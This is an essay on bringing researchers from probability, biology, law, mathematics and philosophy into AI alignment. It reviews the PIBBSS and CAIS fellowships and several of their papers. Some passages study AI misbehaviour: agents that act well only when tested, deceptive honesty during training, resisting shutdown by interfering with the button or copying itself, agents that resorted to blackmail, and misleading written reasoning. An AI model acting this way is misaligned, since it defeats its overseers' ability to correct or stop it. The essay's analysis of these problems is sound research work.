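Suppose an organizer wants to interest probabilists in rare failures. If an AI agent does something dangerous once in a million tasks, a million random tests would have only a 63% chance of catching it, and running that many could be very expensive. Probabilists who study floods or bank failures handle this problem by simulating conditions that make the rare event more likely, then correcting their estimate to account for the change.

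1. **Choose the venue.** The probabilists' own annual conference is best for a first meeting, because people who have never thought about alignment will be there. The organizer should ask for a slot early in the week, so that participants can keep talking at lunch. A theory institute is better for people who already want to spend weeks on a problem.

2. **Recruit a respected host from the discipline.** An invitation from a well-known probabilist will persuade colleagues who would ignore a stranger. The host should help choose the talks and be free to turn down any that would look naive to the audience. The host can also keep the program from drifting toward topics that are familiar but irrelevant.

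3. **Prepare a problem list.** Five or six problems are enough, with a page on each that explains why it matters, what researchers have tried and what would count as progress. For rare failures, the page should mention that a flood doesn't try to avoid detection, while an AI agent might behave well whenever it suspects a test. Participants should get the list a few weeks beforehand, so they can arrive with ideas.

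4. **Bring alignment researchers who can answer objections.** They need to know the standard complaints about their field and the weak points in their own arguments. At least one should have read enough probability theory to recognize when an attendee has already solved part of the problem. Half the time should go to discussion, since the talks can go online.

5. **Fund follow-up visits.** Before the meeting ends, the organizer should offer month-long visits to an alignment group and promise answers within two weeks, as Iliad does for its courses. At the $5,000 that Iliad gives each student for travel and housing, ten visits would cost $50,000, plus office space and the hosts' time. The organizer should also record each participant's home field and ask everyone a year later what they are working on, including those who never visited.

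## Running a summer fellowship: what PIBBSS did and changed

A month-long visit gives a newcomer time to choose a problem, but a researcher from another field usually needs longer to get a result. Fellowships typically last about three months. PIBBSS has run one since 2022 for people who study intelligent behavior in brains, ecosystems, societies and other natural systems. It has published a review of each of its first three seasons, including what went badly, so other organizers can see what it changed and why.

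Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS in 2021. The organization is now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), but the fellowship keeps the old name. The founders were wary of mixing disciplines for its own sake, and for each project they wanted a specific reason to expect an idea to carry over from one field to another.

| Season | Fellows | Mentors | Place | Monthly stipend |
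|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 20 | 14 | Remote, with an optional shared office in Prague | $3,000, plus help with travel and accommodation |
| Summer 2023 | 18 | 11 | Remote at first, then six weeks together in Prague | Not given in the review; housing provided in Prague |
| Summer 2024 | 12 listed projects | At least 9 | London, for three months | Not given in the review |
| Summer 2025 | Not published | Not published | Berkeley or London (undecided when applications opened) | $3,000, plus $1,000 for housing for those who had to move |
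| Summer 2026 | About 20 planned | Not published | London | $4,000, plus help with housing |
| Winter 2026–27 | About 20 planned | Not published | Cape Town | $3,000, plus accommodation, workday meals and a return flight |

In its call for the 2025 season, PIBBSS said it had supported about 50 fellows, which matches the first three rows. By early 2026, PrincInt's *Connecting scientists* put the number of alumni at 73. If that figure includes only fellows, the 2025 cohort had a little over 20 people. PrincInt describes all 73 as placed in government, AI safety labs and universities, but the number looks more like a count of everyone who took part. PrincInt does not seem to have published a review of the 2025 season or of summer 2026.

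### Who applied and who got in

The first call, PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, offered fellows 10 to 12 weeks to work on a project connecting their field to AI safety. According to the organizers' review of 2022, PIBBSS received 121 applications, set work tasks for about 60 applicants, interviewed about 40 and accepted 20, or about one in six applicants.

| Home field in 2022 | Fellows |
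|---|---|
| Formal philosophy and philosophy of science | 5 |
| Complex systems, network theory, physics and biophysics | 4 |
| Neuroscience and computational cognitive science | 4 |
| Evolutionary biology, genomics and other biology | 3 |
| Economics | 2 |
| Chemistry | 1 |
| Computational social science | 1 |

Six of the 20 fellows had almost no previous contact with the subject of AI risk. Ten knew of it but had not taken part in technical discussions, and only four had. This is evidence that the fellowship reached real outsiders, which most grant calls lack. It was good at attracting philosophers, physicists and brain scientists, less good with biologists, and poor with people who study law, politics or institutions.

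PIBBSS has since changed how it finds and selects people. For 2025, it offered $300 to anyone who referred a successful applicant. For the Cape Town season, it asked for a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words, then held up to three rounds of interviews. The interviews also helped applicants draft a project and find a mentor, so they didn't need either when they applied.

The calendar affects who can take part as much as selection does. Applications for summer 2026 closed in January, which gave academics several months to arrange a summer away. For Cape Town, PIBBSS planned to make final decisions by mid-September for a November start. That season runs until February, in the middle of the teaching year at most northern universities, but it suits academics in the southern hemisphere much better because their long break falls then.

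### A season from start to finish

In 2022 the fellows took part in a six-week reading group on AI risk before the fellowship began. They then met the organizers and some of the mentors at a retreat outside Oxford. Some sessions covered the basic arguments, such as why systems with very different goals might all have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Others introduced information theory and reinforcement learning. The organizers also taught fellows to look for where an analogy fails.

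Each fellow then worked on a project for about three months, in most cases with a mentor. Organizers checked in every week. About every two weeks, an alignment researcher or someone from another field, such as the biologist Michael Levin, gave a talk.

The second retreat, near Prague, came a few weeks before the fellowship ended. Fellows presented unfinished work while they still had time to use the comments. They also practiced handling disagreements by having both people look for the belief that, if it changed, would change their minds. Among other questions, they discussed whether representations play a different kind of role in human thought than in a single cell.

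Ammann and Dušan Nešić ran the 2023 season and describe three additions they made in *Retrospective*. Everyone spent the second half of the season in the same office in Prague. Fellows wrote reports at the start, middle and end. The season closed with a symposium that had about 170 visitors.

The reports covered the research goal, the plan, how the results might reduce risk, and progress so far. They also included a pre-mortem, in which the author imagines that the project has failed and explains why. For example, a neuroscientist might predict that the programming would take too long, and could ask for help in June instead of discovering the problem in August.

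Fellows valued the time together. One said the Prague office made it possible to write most of a paper of over 70 pages in about six weeks. Another listed around ten new actual or potential collaborators. A mentor who came for a week wished the visit had been longer.

In 2024 the fellows spent the whole season in London at LISA, a workplace shared by AI safety researchers. According to its review of that year, PIBBSS also hired a program director, Clem von Stengel, who organized extra events with researchers in the city. PIBBSS had to drop the closing retreat to save money and later regretted it, because a proper ending mattered more than the organizers had expected. They also wanted the cohort to be closer. The plan for Cape Town includes both retreats again.

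### The organizers' verdict on the results

The organizers wrote all of these assessments themselves, and they had reasons to present the fellowship well. After 2022 they applied for funding to repeat it, and the 2024 review opens with an invitation to apply for 2025. They also chose which comments from fellows and mentors to publish. Still, they were open about the fellowship's faults, and these admissions are more credible than the praise.

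For 2022, PIBBSS judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on a promising line of research. It believed that 11 to 15 gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment, and that the fellowship had a significant counterfactual effect on 12. It explained that it chose the last figure mainly because many fellows had known little about the subject before. Those fellows probably learned something they would otherwise have missed, but the 12 could include some who then went back to their original fields.

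Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey in 2022. Eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, and six of them said it was better. The benefits they mentioned included new perspectives on their own research, future collaborators and the results of the projects. The organizers counted three to five lasting collaborations between fellows and mentors.

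The 2023 review has no comparable figures, but the organizers thought the season went better than the first and were surprised by how many fellows stayed committed to work on AI risk. They quoted a mentor who saw a 20% chance that one fellow would "clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment". The prediction shows how impressed the mentor was, but it is weak evidence of what the fellow had achieved.

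In 2024, six of eight mentors rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10. Eight of nine said they were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again, and most considered mentoring more useful than their typical work. One described a fellow's output as "a 70th percentile paper" in the study of neural networks' internal mechanisms. PIBBSS asked different questions in 2022 and 2024, so the figures can't show whether mentors became more satisfied.

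The 2022 results varied with the subject. About half the projects were on agent foundations, complex systems or the nature of artificial minds, and about half of these gained momentum. Philosophers and physicists could use much of their existing vocabulary, because they study similar questions in their own fields. But a better theory of agents may take a long time to make any AI system safer.

Projects on prosaic alignment, which deals with today's machine-learning systems, were harder. Natural selection and neural network training both keep changes that work, but a biologist has to know what in the network corresponds to a gene or a population before applying a theorem about evolution. Mentors were less enthusiastic about these projects, and most of the fellows who did well on them already knew some machine learning.

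### The faults of 2022 and their remedies

PIBBSS identified five main faults in its first season.

| Fault | Remedy | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too little written work | Three reports, a symposium and more attention to output | Good: only one of the 18 fellows in 2023 is listed as having submitted nothing in writing |
| Weak teaching of machine learning | More lessons on it, more help with projects, and a preference for people with some experience | Mixed: more projects used current AI systems in 2024, but fellows still needed more technical support |
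| Academic incentives that competed with the fellowship | More care in selection, and encouragement to release unfinished work | Unclear: PIBBSS went on to recruit more senior academics |
| Junior fellows struggled | A preference for people with graduate-level research experience or more | Good for the fellowship, but it leaves junior researchers out |
| Few people from political and legal theory | From 2025, a track on cooperation, referral payments and wider calls | None published |

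A commenter on the 2022 review noticed the lack of written work and asked why the review praised research without linking to it. The organizers replied that some fellows had submitted papers to academic venues, some were still working, and some projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's own research. Part of the problem was that academic publishing is slow. A 2022 project on how motivation guides learning over a lifetime, which PIBBSS cited in a later request for donations, appeared at a cognitive science conference in 2024.

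The reports and the symposium gave fellows earlier deadlines. In 2024, 11 of the 12 listed projects had a recorded talk. The remaining project belonged to a journalist who was preparing to write about AI safety for a general audience.

It is harder to tell how much the teaching improved. PIBBSS planned lessons on machine-learning algorithms and interpretability, and said it would prefer fellows with some experience for prosaic projects. If the later projects were better, either change could explain it. PIBBSS has also paired academics with experienced research engineers, which may help more than a lecture. A theorist needs to know enough to design an experiment but may not need to write all the code.

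PIBBSS suspected that academic incentives had led fellows in 2022 to aim for formal papers when a forum post would have brought comments sooner. Other commitments also left some fellows with less time for the fellowship. The typical 2023 fellow was a late-stage doctoral student or a postdoc, and the 2024 cohort was more senior still. Researchers at these stages have strong reasons to publish in their own fields. PIBBSS seems to have adapted to this in practice, and its 2023 fellows went on to publish a law article and a paper at a conference on multi-agent systems. Adapting may be the better solution, since an assistant professor who writes only forum posts risks losing the job. A stay in Prague or London also takes fellows away from their departments' daily demands.

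Choosing more experienced people probably did a lot to improve results. Fellows in 2023 had, on average, about three more years of research experience than those in 2022. But the organizers introduced the shared office, the reports and the symposium in the same year, so nobody can separate the effects. An organizer with little money should probably start with the reports, because they cost almost nothing, while six weeks of housing and office space for 18 people is expensive.

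Junior researchers need a more structured program. One ran in Cape Town in early 2026. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, it trained junior researchers in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with each other and with people. AI Safety South Africa led the program and built on the PIBBSS fellowship.

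PIBBSS has struggled to attract social scientists and has tried hardest to do so since 2025. Most of the 2023 projects still concerned natural systems, and none of the 12 in 2024 was about law or political theory. For 2025 PIBBSS therefore offered up to six places to people who study cooperation, in a track funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation. The relevant fields it named included political science, behavioral economics, organizational psychology and anthropology.

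The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes an earlier project that shows what such a fellow might do. Aron Vallinder had groups of AI agents play economic games and studied when stable norms of cooperation spread among them, a question an anthropologist would recognize. PIBBSS has not published the home fields of its 2025 or 2026 fellows, so we cannot tell whether the new track brought in the people it was meant for.

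### A law professor on liability for AI disasters

Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor at Touro University's law school, joined the 2023 season and wrote *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Tort law covers when someone who harms another person has to pay compensation. In most accident cases, the victim has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. That is difficult when even the developers can't explain why an AI system did something, because nobody knows what reasonable care would have required.

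Under strict liability, by contrast, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Courts have long applied this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, and Weil's framework applies it to the training and use of advanced AI. A company would then have to count the harm it might cause as its own cost, and would have a reason to look for precautions that no court or regulator has thought of.

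This doesn't work for the worst disasters, because no company or insurer could cover the damage. Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court orders on top of compensation. After a smaller accident, the court would make the company pay for the much larger disaster it had risked.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases an AI system with a flaw that has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The average cost of that risk is $10 million. But the company can never pay more than $100 billion, so its own average cost is only $100,000, and other people bear the remaining $9.9 million. The same flaw also has a 1% chance of causing a minor accident that the company could easily pay for. If the court adds $990 million in punitive damages after a minor accident, the company's average cost rises by 1% of $990 million, or $9.9 million. The company then faces the whole cost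 of the risk before it releases the system.

The scheme has difficulties. A court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand. If the disaster comes without a minor accident first, the court has no earlier case in which to make the company pay. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behavior, so they or the legislature would have to change the rules.

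Even so, the project shows what a lawyer can add. Weil knew which legal tool fitted the problem, where it would fail, and which other tool might fill the gap. An engineer would probably not have known any of this. The work belongs to AI safety in the wider sense, because it changes companies' incentives rather than the goals of their AI systems.

Weil published the paper in 2024. PIBBSS says that people in AI safety received it well and that Vox covered it. This shows that the paper got attention, but not that it changed any law. Weil kept the post at Touro, became a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, and joined PIBBSS's board. Weil credits the fellowship with "my start in AI safety", which is fairly good evidence of a counterfactual effect, although the quote comes from PrincInt's own website.

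### A cancer researcher on the parts of a language model

Matthew Clarke came to the 2024 season from cancer research. Clarke had completed a PhD at Cambridge on using computer models of networks to find better combinations of breast cancer treatments, and then worked at University College London on how cancers become resistant to treatment. Both projects aimed to understand a system whose parts affect each other.

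Interpretability researchers face a similar task with language models. A model produces long lists of numbers for each piece of text it processes, and researchers want to know which concepts those numbers represent. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called latents, and describes each list as a combination of a few of them. One latent might be active when the text is about money, and another when it is in French.

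Researchers usually examine latents one at a time, which makes most sense if latents are independent. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom tested whether they are. If one latent is active in 2% of cases and another in 3%, chance alone would make both active in 6 cases out of 10,000. If both are active in 100, they are probably connected. Researchers can draw a line between every such pair and look for clusters, much as a biologist might map which proteins in a cell work together.

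Most latents were independent, but a small fraction formed clusters. Clarke explains in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* that the work used GPT-2 Small, an early and simple language model. Some clusters seemed to combine simple meanings into a more complex one. Others appeared where the text was ambiguous. For example, latents for rivers and finance might both be active at the word "bank" until the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear. In these cases, a researcher can learn more from the whole cluster than from each latent separately.

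This result helps researchers judge when to trust the tool, but it is more limited than PIBBSS's review implies. PIBBSS writes that finding patterns "rather than independence" challenges basic assumptions about the tool, whereas Clarke writes in *Compositionality and Ambiguity* that researchers can still largely interpret the latents individually. The clusters also become smaller and rarer as the autoencoder's dictionary grows, which suggests that they mostly occur when the dictionary is too small to have a separate entry for each fine distinction.

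Clarke's home field contributed experience with networks and, in the organizers' view, rigorous scientific methods, but no particular fact about cancer. Elsewhere, PIBBSS has criticized interpretability researchers for doing too little to rule out that a pattern is an accident. One way to do that is to compare the pattern with chance, which is routine in biology.

Clarke and colleagues published the work on the forum LessWrong, and the question they studied is still open. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) also examines sets of active latents, and finds preliminary evidence that such sets are meaningful. But when the researchers changed the meaning of a text in controlled ways, the set of active latents did not change in proportion. This suggests that the meaning of ordinary text is more than a list of separate features. The later study addresses much the same question, but that alone doesn't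 prove Clarke's project influenced it.

Clarke stayed in alignment and is now a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways to stop a model from picking up unwanted behavior while it learns something useful, and consistently found a trade-off between preventing the unwanted behavior and learning the useful one.

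### A mathematician on which solutions training prefers

Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, works on geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study shapes. In 2024 Liokumovich applied it to singular learning theory. This theory uses the geometry of a network's possible settings to explain which solution the network reaches as it learns.

Training adjusts a network's numbers, called parameters. Each setting of the parameters has an error, which can be pictured as the height of a point in a landscape. In textbook statistics, the best setting lies at the bottom of a bowl. But many different settings of a neural network do exactly the same thing, so the lowest points can form valleys that cross.

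A landscape with only two parameters, *x* and *y*, each between −1 and 1, is enough to show why this matters.

| Error | Lowest ground | Share of settings with error below 0.0001 | λ | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*² + *y*² | The bottom of a bowl | 0.008% | 1 | 1 |
| *x*² | A straight valley | 1% | ½ | 1 |
| *x*²*y*² | Two valleys that cross | 5.6% | ½ | 2 |

The learning coefficient λ measures how fast the good region shrinks as the limit on error becomes stricter. If the limit becomes 100 times smaller, the bowl's good region also becomes 100 times smaller, but the straight valley's becomes only 10 times smaller. The number *m* accounts for the extra room where valleys cross. In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of parameters, but it is lower in a singular model, such as a neural network.

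A central formula of the theory, which *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) sets out, uses these numbers to score a solution after *n* training examples:

*F* = *nL* + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + *R*

Here *F* is the free energy, *L* is the average error of the best setting, and *R* is a remainder that on average stays about the same size as *n* grows. A lower *F* is better. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10, and a complex one has λ = 20 but an average error that is lower by 0.001. With 1,000 examples, the complex solution's better fit lowers its *F* by only 1 relative to the simple one, while its extra complexity raises it by 69, so the simple solution is better. With a million examples, the better fit lowers *F* by 1,000 and the extra complexity raises it by 138, so the complex solution is better. A learning system can therefore switch from the simple solution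 to the complex one as it gets more data.

If two solutions fit the training data equally well, *nL* is the same for both and the other terms determine which is favored. Alignment researchers care about this case because an honest system and one that only behaves honestly during training could fit the same data. With a million examples, λ log *n* is 6.9 for both valley shapes in the table, and the next term gives the crossing an advantage of 2.6. A difference of 3 in *R* would be enough to reverse the order. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) also predicts that the smaller terms will matter when a system learns a computer program from examples.

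Liokumovich worked out some of these smaller terms, including the constant one. The constant depends partly on the prior, the plausibility assigned to each setting before any data arrive. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to settings where a small change in parameters changes the predictions a lot. Moving along the bottom of a valley doesn't change the predictions at all, so the usual formula gives those settings no weight, although they include the best ones. Liokumovich extended the prior to cover such cases. Someone trained in geometry would naturally ask how volumes behave near a crossing, and few machine-learning engineers would have the tools to answer.

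An important limitation of the theory is that it describes an ideal learner that weighs every possible setting at once, while engineers train a network by moving it step by step through the landscape. Another PIBBSS fellow, Guillaume Corlouer, had simulated such step-by-step training in 2023 with very small models. The theory's predictions held when training moved from ordinary regions into singular ones, but seemed to fail when it got stuck in a singular region. A more exact formula for the ideal learner will help alignment only if real training behaves enough like that learner.

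At the end of the 2024 season, PIBBSS listed a recorded talk on Liokumovich's project, but no paper. The project's title referred to minimum description length, the principle that the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) later connected this principle to singular learning theory. In an ordinary model with a million examples, each parameter takes about 10 bits to describe precisely enough. A singular model can need far fewer bits in total than its parameter count suggests. There is no sign that Liokumovich's project led to this paper, but the paper confirms that other researchers found the question worth pursuing.

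Mathematicians can now get into the subject more easily. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) groups open problems by field, includes a section for people who work in analysis and geometry, and tells them they need no experience in AI safety. In 2024 Liokumovich was fortunate to find a topic that fitted so well, and PIBBSS thinks the move might not have happened without the fellowship. Liokumovich planned to keep working with researchers in the area and to direct graduate students and postdocs toward it. That one summer place may therefore have brought several mathematicians into the field, but PIBBSS does not seem to have reported whether any of the students or postdocs joined.

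## Recruiting from one discipline: fellowships for philosophers

In a mixed cohort like PIBBSS's, a mathematician may be the only fellow who can check the proofs. An organizer can avoid this by recruiting from one field. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit founded by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, recruited only philosophers. According to CAIS's *About Us*, it chose them because the concepts of AI safety are still "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined", and philosophers have practice with such concepts.

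### The 2023 fellowship

*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered PhD students and postdocs $60,000 each to work on conceptual problems from January to August 2023. CAIS also paid student fees and a housing stipend. The grant comes to about $8,600 a month over seven months, nearly three times what PIBBSS paid its fellows in 2022.

The fellows also included Simon Goldstein, then an associate professor at Australian Catholic University, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, then an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark. The program covered one semester and a summer, which suits American academics fairly well, but one doctoral student commented on the forum announcement that seven months away was too much that year and asked whether the program would run again. The organizers replied that fellows had to work full-time and could continue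 their own research only if it fitted the program.

Open Philanthropy gave CAIS $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool) and prizes for safety competitions at a machine-learning conference. It has not published a breakdown. Grants for a dozen fellows would come to $720,000, about half the total.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists 13 guest speakers. Nine were philosophers or ethicists, including Peter Railton and Lara Buchak, and four were machine-learning researchers, including Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. CAIS does not seem to have given each fellow a technical mentor. Halfway through the fellowship, the fellows sought comments on their drafts by posting them as *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers.

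### What the fellows published

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says on its program page that the fellows produced 18 original papers. *AISN #28* (2023), its review of the year, lists 21, along with two books and three workshops at philosophy conferences. The higher figure is probably a later count. Both figures include drafts, and CAIS's news list records only four journal articles by October 2023.

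More followed in a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, a leading philosophy journal. The Dutch national library's Digitale Bibliotheek lists 22 articles in the issue, at least six of them by people from the fellowship. That brings the total to at least ten journal articles, though CAIS may not have counted all of them among its eighteen.

| Journal | Articles by fellows | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
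| *Philosophical Studies* | At least 6 | Shutdown (2), whether AI systems would seek power (2), moral rules for AI, the definition of AI safety |
| *AI & Society* | 2 | Language agents, AI as a substitute for human research subjects |
| *Inquiry* | 1 | Prediction and preference |
| *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* | 1 | What it means for a language model to represent something |

This is a good result for a dozen people, but the special issue was not an independent test of their work. Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited it, and it includes *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which Kirk-Giannini wrote with another fellow, Jacqueline Harding. CAIS said the issue had received over 30 papers by the end of 2023. If the 22 published articles were among them, the editors accepted more than half, a very high rate for a leading journal. Anonymous referees did review at least one of the fellows'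 papers, since its author thanks them.

The issue also gave other philosophers a reason to write about AI safety, and people outside the fellowship seem to have written most of its articles. CAIS reports that the fellows received $50,000 to run a workshop for technical and conceptual researchers.

Some of the papers challenged existing ideas in alignment. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro considers AI systems that follow strict moral rules, such as rules against doing harm, and argues that good moral rules and safe behavior are less closely connected than many people expect.

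### Language agents and the risk of catastrophe

A language agent is a program built around a language model. The program keeps files of ordinary English sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, goals and plans. It adds what the agent observes to these files, then prompts the language model for the agent's next action. In one experiment, researchers put such agents in a simulated town, and an agent with the goal of running for election spent the day persuading the neighbors to vote for it.

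Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, argue that this design makes three alignment problems easier.

1. **Stating the goal.** Engineers usually turn a goal into a score, and a system may find an unwanted way to raise it. One team wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the red brick over. People can simply tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one.
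2. **Learning the right goal.** Another team trained a system to open chests with keys, in a game where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went on collecting them for their own sake. A language agent that knows what keys are for should take only as many as it needs.
3. **Understanding the system.** Nobody can easily read reasons off a neural network's numbers, but anyone can read an agent's goals and plans in English.

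They then estimate how this changes the risk that humans lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work. They start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimates, in which each step is conditional on the ones before it.

| Step toward catastrophe | Carlsmith | Smaller reduction | Larger reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than equally capable unsafe AGI | 40% | 20% | 4% |
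| Some AGI systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All four** | **10%** | **1.9%** | **0.05%** |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's multiplication is right, but their reductions are guesses. They write that language agents should cut the risk by about a factor of ten, yet the smaller reduction cuts it by a factor of five and the larger one by 200. They offer the numbers as illustrations, and their argument depends on whether the three problems get easier.

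The main objection is that the problems may come back inside the language model, which is itself a trained neural network. A future model with its own goals, if asked to plan a party, might write a plan that secretly served those goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model it is controlling an agent, and that its parameters don't change while the agent runs. The model would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's files, where people could read it.

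Commenters on the forum version objected that a capable model could guess from the text it receives that it is part of an agent, and could work out the same hidden plan again at every step without writing it down. They also expected developers to train the models themselves on agents' tasks by rewarding success, which would bring back the problem of stating the goal as a score.

The commenters now seem closer to right. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini correctly predicted that agents with instructions in plain English would become common. But developers do use rewards to train language models on such tasks, and some of the agents in the Anthropic fellows' experiment resorted to blackmail. Written reasoning can also mislead, as researchers had already found when two models gave biased answers without mentioning the hint that had swayed them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce this with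 GPT-4, but one informal test of one model is weak evidence that written reasoning can be trusted.

The philosopher Inchul Yum raised a different objection in 2024, arguing that an AI system that is easy to align is also easy for criminals to use, so progress on alignment may do more harm than good. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini answers that Yum counts harms, such as surveillance, that better AI would bring whether or not anyone solved alignment. He also says Yum leaves out the catastrophe that alignment is meant to prevent. On his view, alignment should be judged by how much it changes the chance of each outcome.

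The reply is careful, but Yum had accepted that language agents make alignment easier, so the two philosophers never discussed that claim, the weakest part of the original paper. Forum commenters who knew how developers train models discussed it instead.

There is little sign that the paper influenced how anyone builds AI systems. Programmers were already making language agents when it appeared, and had commercial reasons to continue. Goldstein later acknowledged that systems with such a clear structure might "just not work that well", even if they are safer.

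### The shutdown problem

Elliott Thornley, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, worked on a problem that alignment researchers had posed in 2015. The problem is to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it, and otherwise does its job well. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about why such an agent is hard to design. CAIS was one of three funders of this work.

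The first theorem concerns an agent that cares whether it is shut down. Suppose it expects a 30% chance that people will press the shutdown button, and could reduce that to 10% by interfering. If it would rather keep running, it will interfere, because that makes the outcome it prefers more likely. An agent that would rather be shut down will try to get someone to press the button. The proof needs six conditions, most of them modest, such as that the agent thinks one step ahead.

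A safe agent, then, should have no preference about the button. The second theorem shows why that is difficult to achieve in a useful agent. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts may have a short run, ending in early shutdown, or a long one, and may find zero to five facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length.

Suppose the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and one fact in a long run. It prefers two facts in a long run to one, so it must also prefer them to three in a short run. By the same reasoning, for each short run there is at most one long run that the agent finds equally good. It can therefore be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to care about the button.

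Thornley's third theorem covers the possibility that an agent might decide interfering isn't worth the time and energy. Any useful agent has to be patient enough to give up something now for more later. If it would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it will give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding tomorrow's 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more.

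Thornley doubts that engineers could rely on training the agent to dislike interfering with the button. An agent that has learned not to block someone's path to the button might still talk them out of pressing it, build a decoy button or copy itself elsewhere. Engineers could train against each trick they thought of, but they couldn't tell whether the agent had learned a general rule or a list of forbidden tricks. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent from interfering when it had an unusually good opportunity.

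The argument has a gap that Thornley partly acknowledges. The third theorem shows that an agent would give up something to control the button, but not that this sacrifice would be enough to gain control. If the agent would always lose more by interfering than it stood to gain, it would leave the button alone. The theorems also describe agents that act as if they had consistent preferences, and a trained neural network may fit that description only roughly.

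An agent that leaves the button alone must break at least one of the theorems' conditions, so Thornley treats each condition as a candidate to give up. Thornley went on to study completeness, which requires an agent to rank any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. People often break this condition. Someone who can't choose between careers in music and medicine may still be undecided after the orchestra offers another $100 a year. An agent might be undecided in the same way between short and long runs, while still preferring more facts in runs of the same length. It could then be useful without a reason to touch the button.

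Alignment researchers had more contact with this project than with most of the others. Thornley thanks Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, and John Wentworth, who spoke at the Sapporo workshop. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of approaches to safety, D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini (2025) list corrigibility, the wider problem of building AI systems that accept correction, among the subjects to which philosophers can contribute most. Both reviewers came from the fellowship, so their assessment is not independent. None of this shows that an AI company has trained a model on Thornley's principles.

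### Why there was no second cohort

The organizers wrote in 2022 that a repeat would depend partly on the results, and that they would be "excited to run this again" if the fellowship went well. In its review of 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that the fellowship had "greatly accelerate[d]" AI safety's growth into an interdisciplinary field. But the plans for 2024 in the same review cover biological risks, international coordination and technical research for safety standards, and do not mention philosophers. CAIS does not seem to have run a second cohort or explained why it didn't.

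### Later programs for philosophers

The Future Impact Group (FIG) fellowship requires at most about a tenth of the time a CAIS fellow spent. According to FIG's *Our Fellowship*, associates work remotely for 5 to 10 hours a week over 12 weeks, or 60 to 120 hours in all. FIG does not seem to advertise a stipend, but a doctoral student can take part without leaving their department.

FIG also differs in its aim, mainly offering research experience on projects led by established researchers, whereas CAIS wanted original papers from its fellows. Thornley and Hendrycks both led FIG projects in spring 2025. Thornley asked for a good understanding of decision theory and expected a blog post first, then a joint paper if the work went well. One topic he suggested was whether training agents to be impatient would keep them under control, a question that follows directly from the third theorem. Hendrycks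 wanted people who had taken several deep-learning courses and co-written a conference paper, so few philosophers would have qualified. FIG also recruits computer scientists, and many of its philosophy projects are about whether AI systems could be conscious, which is a separate question from alignment.

Henke (2025), in *VISITING FELLOWSHIP*, invited established academics to spend six weeks at the University of London's Institute of Philosophy, from 19 May to 27 June 2025. A stay of that length at the end of the academic year is much easier to arrange than one of seven months, but it's about as long as the residency that Iliad replaced. Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship pays far more than any of these.

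### One discipline or several

Fellows from the same discipline can start working together immediately. At least three of the ten journal articles have two or more fellows as authors, and Thornley also thanks D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini for comments. Fellows also know which journals might take a paper and what referees will object to. The choice of journals is growing. Löhr's *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of “Philosophy of AI”* introduces a journal that charges neither authors nor readers, and Goldstein co-wrote its opening paper.

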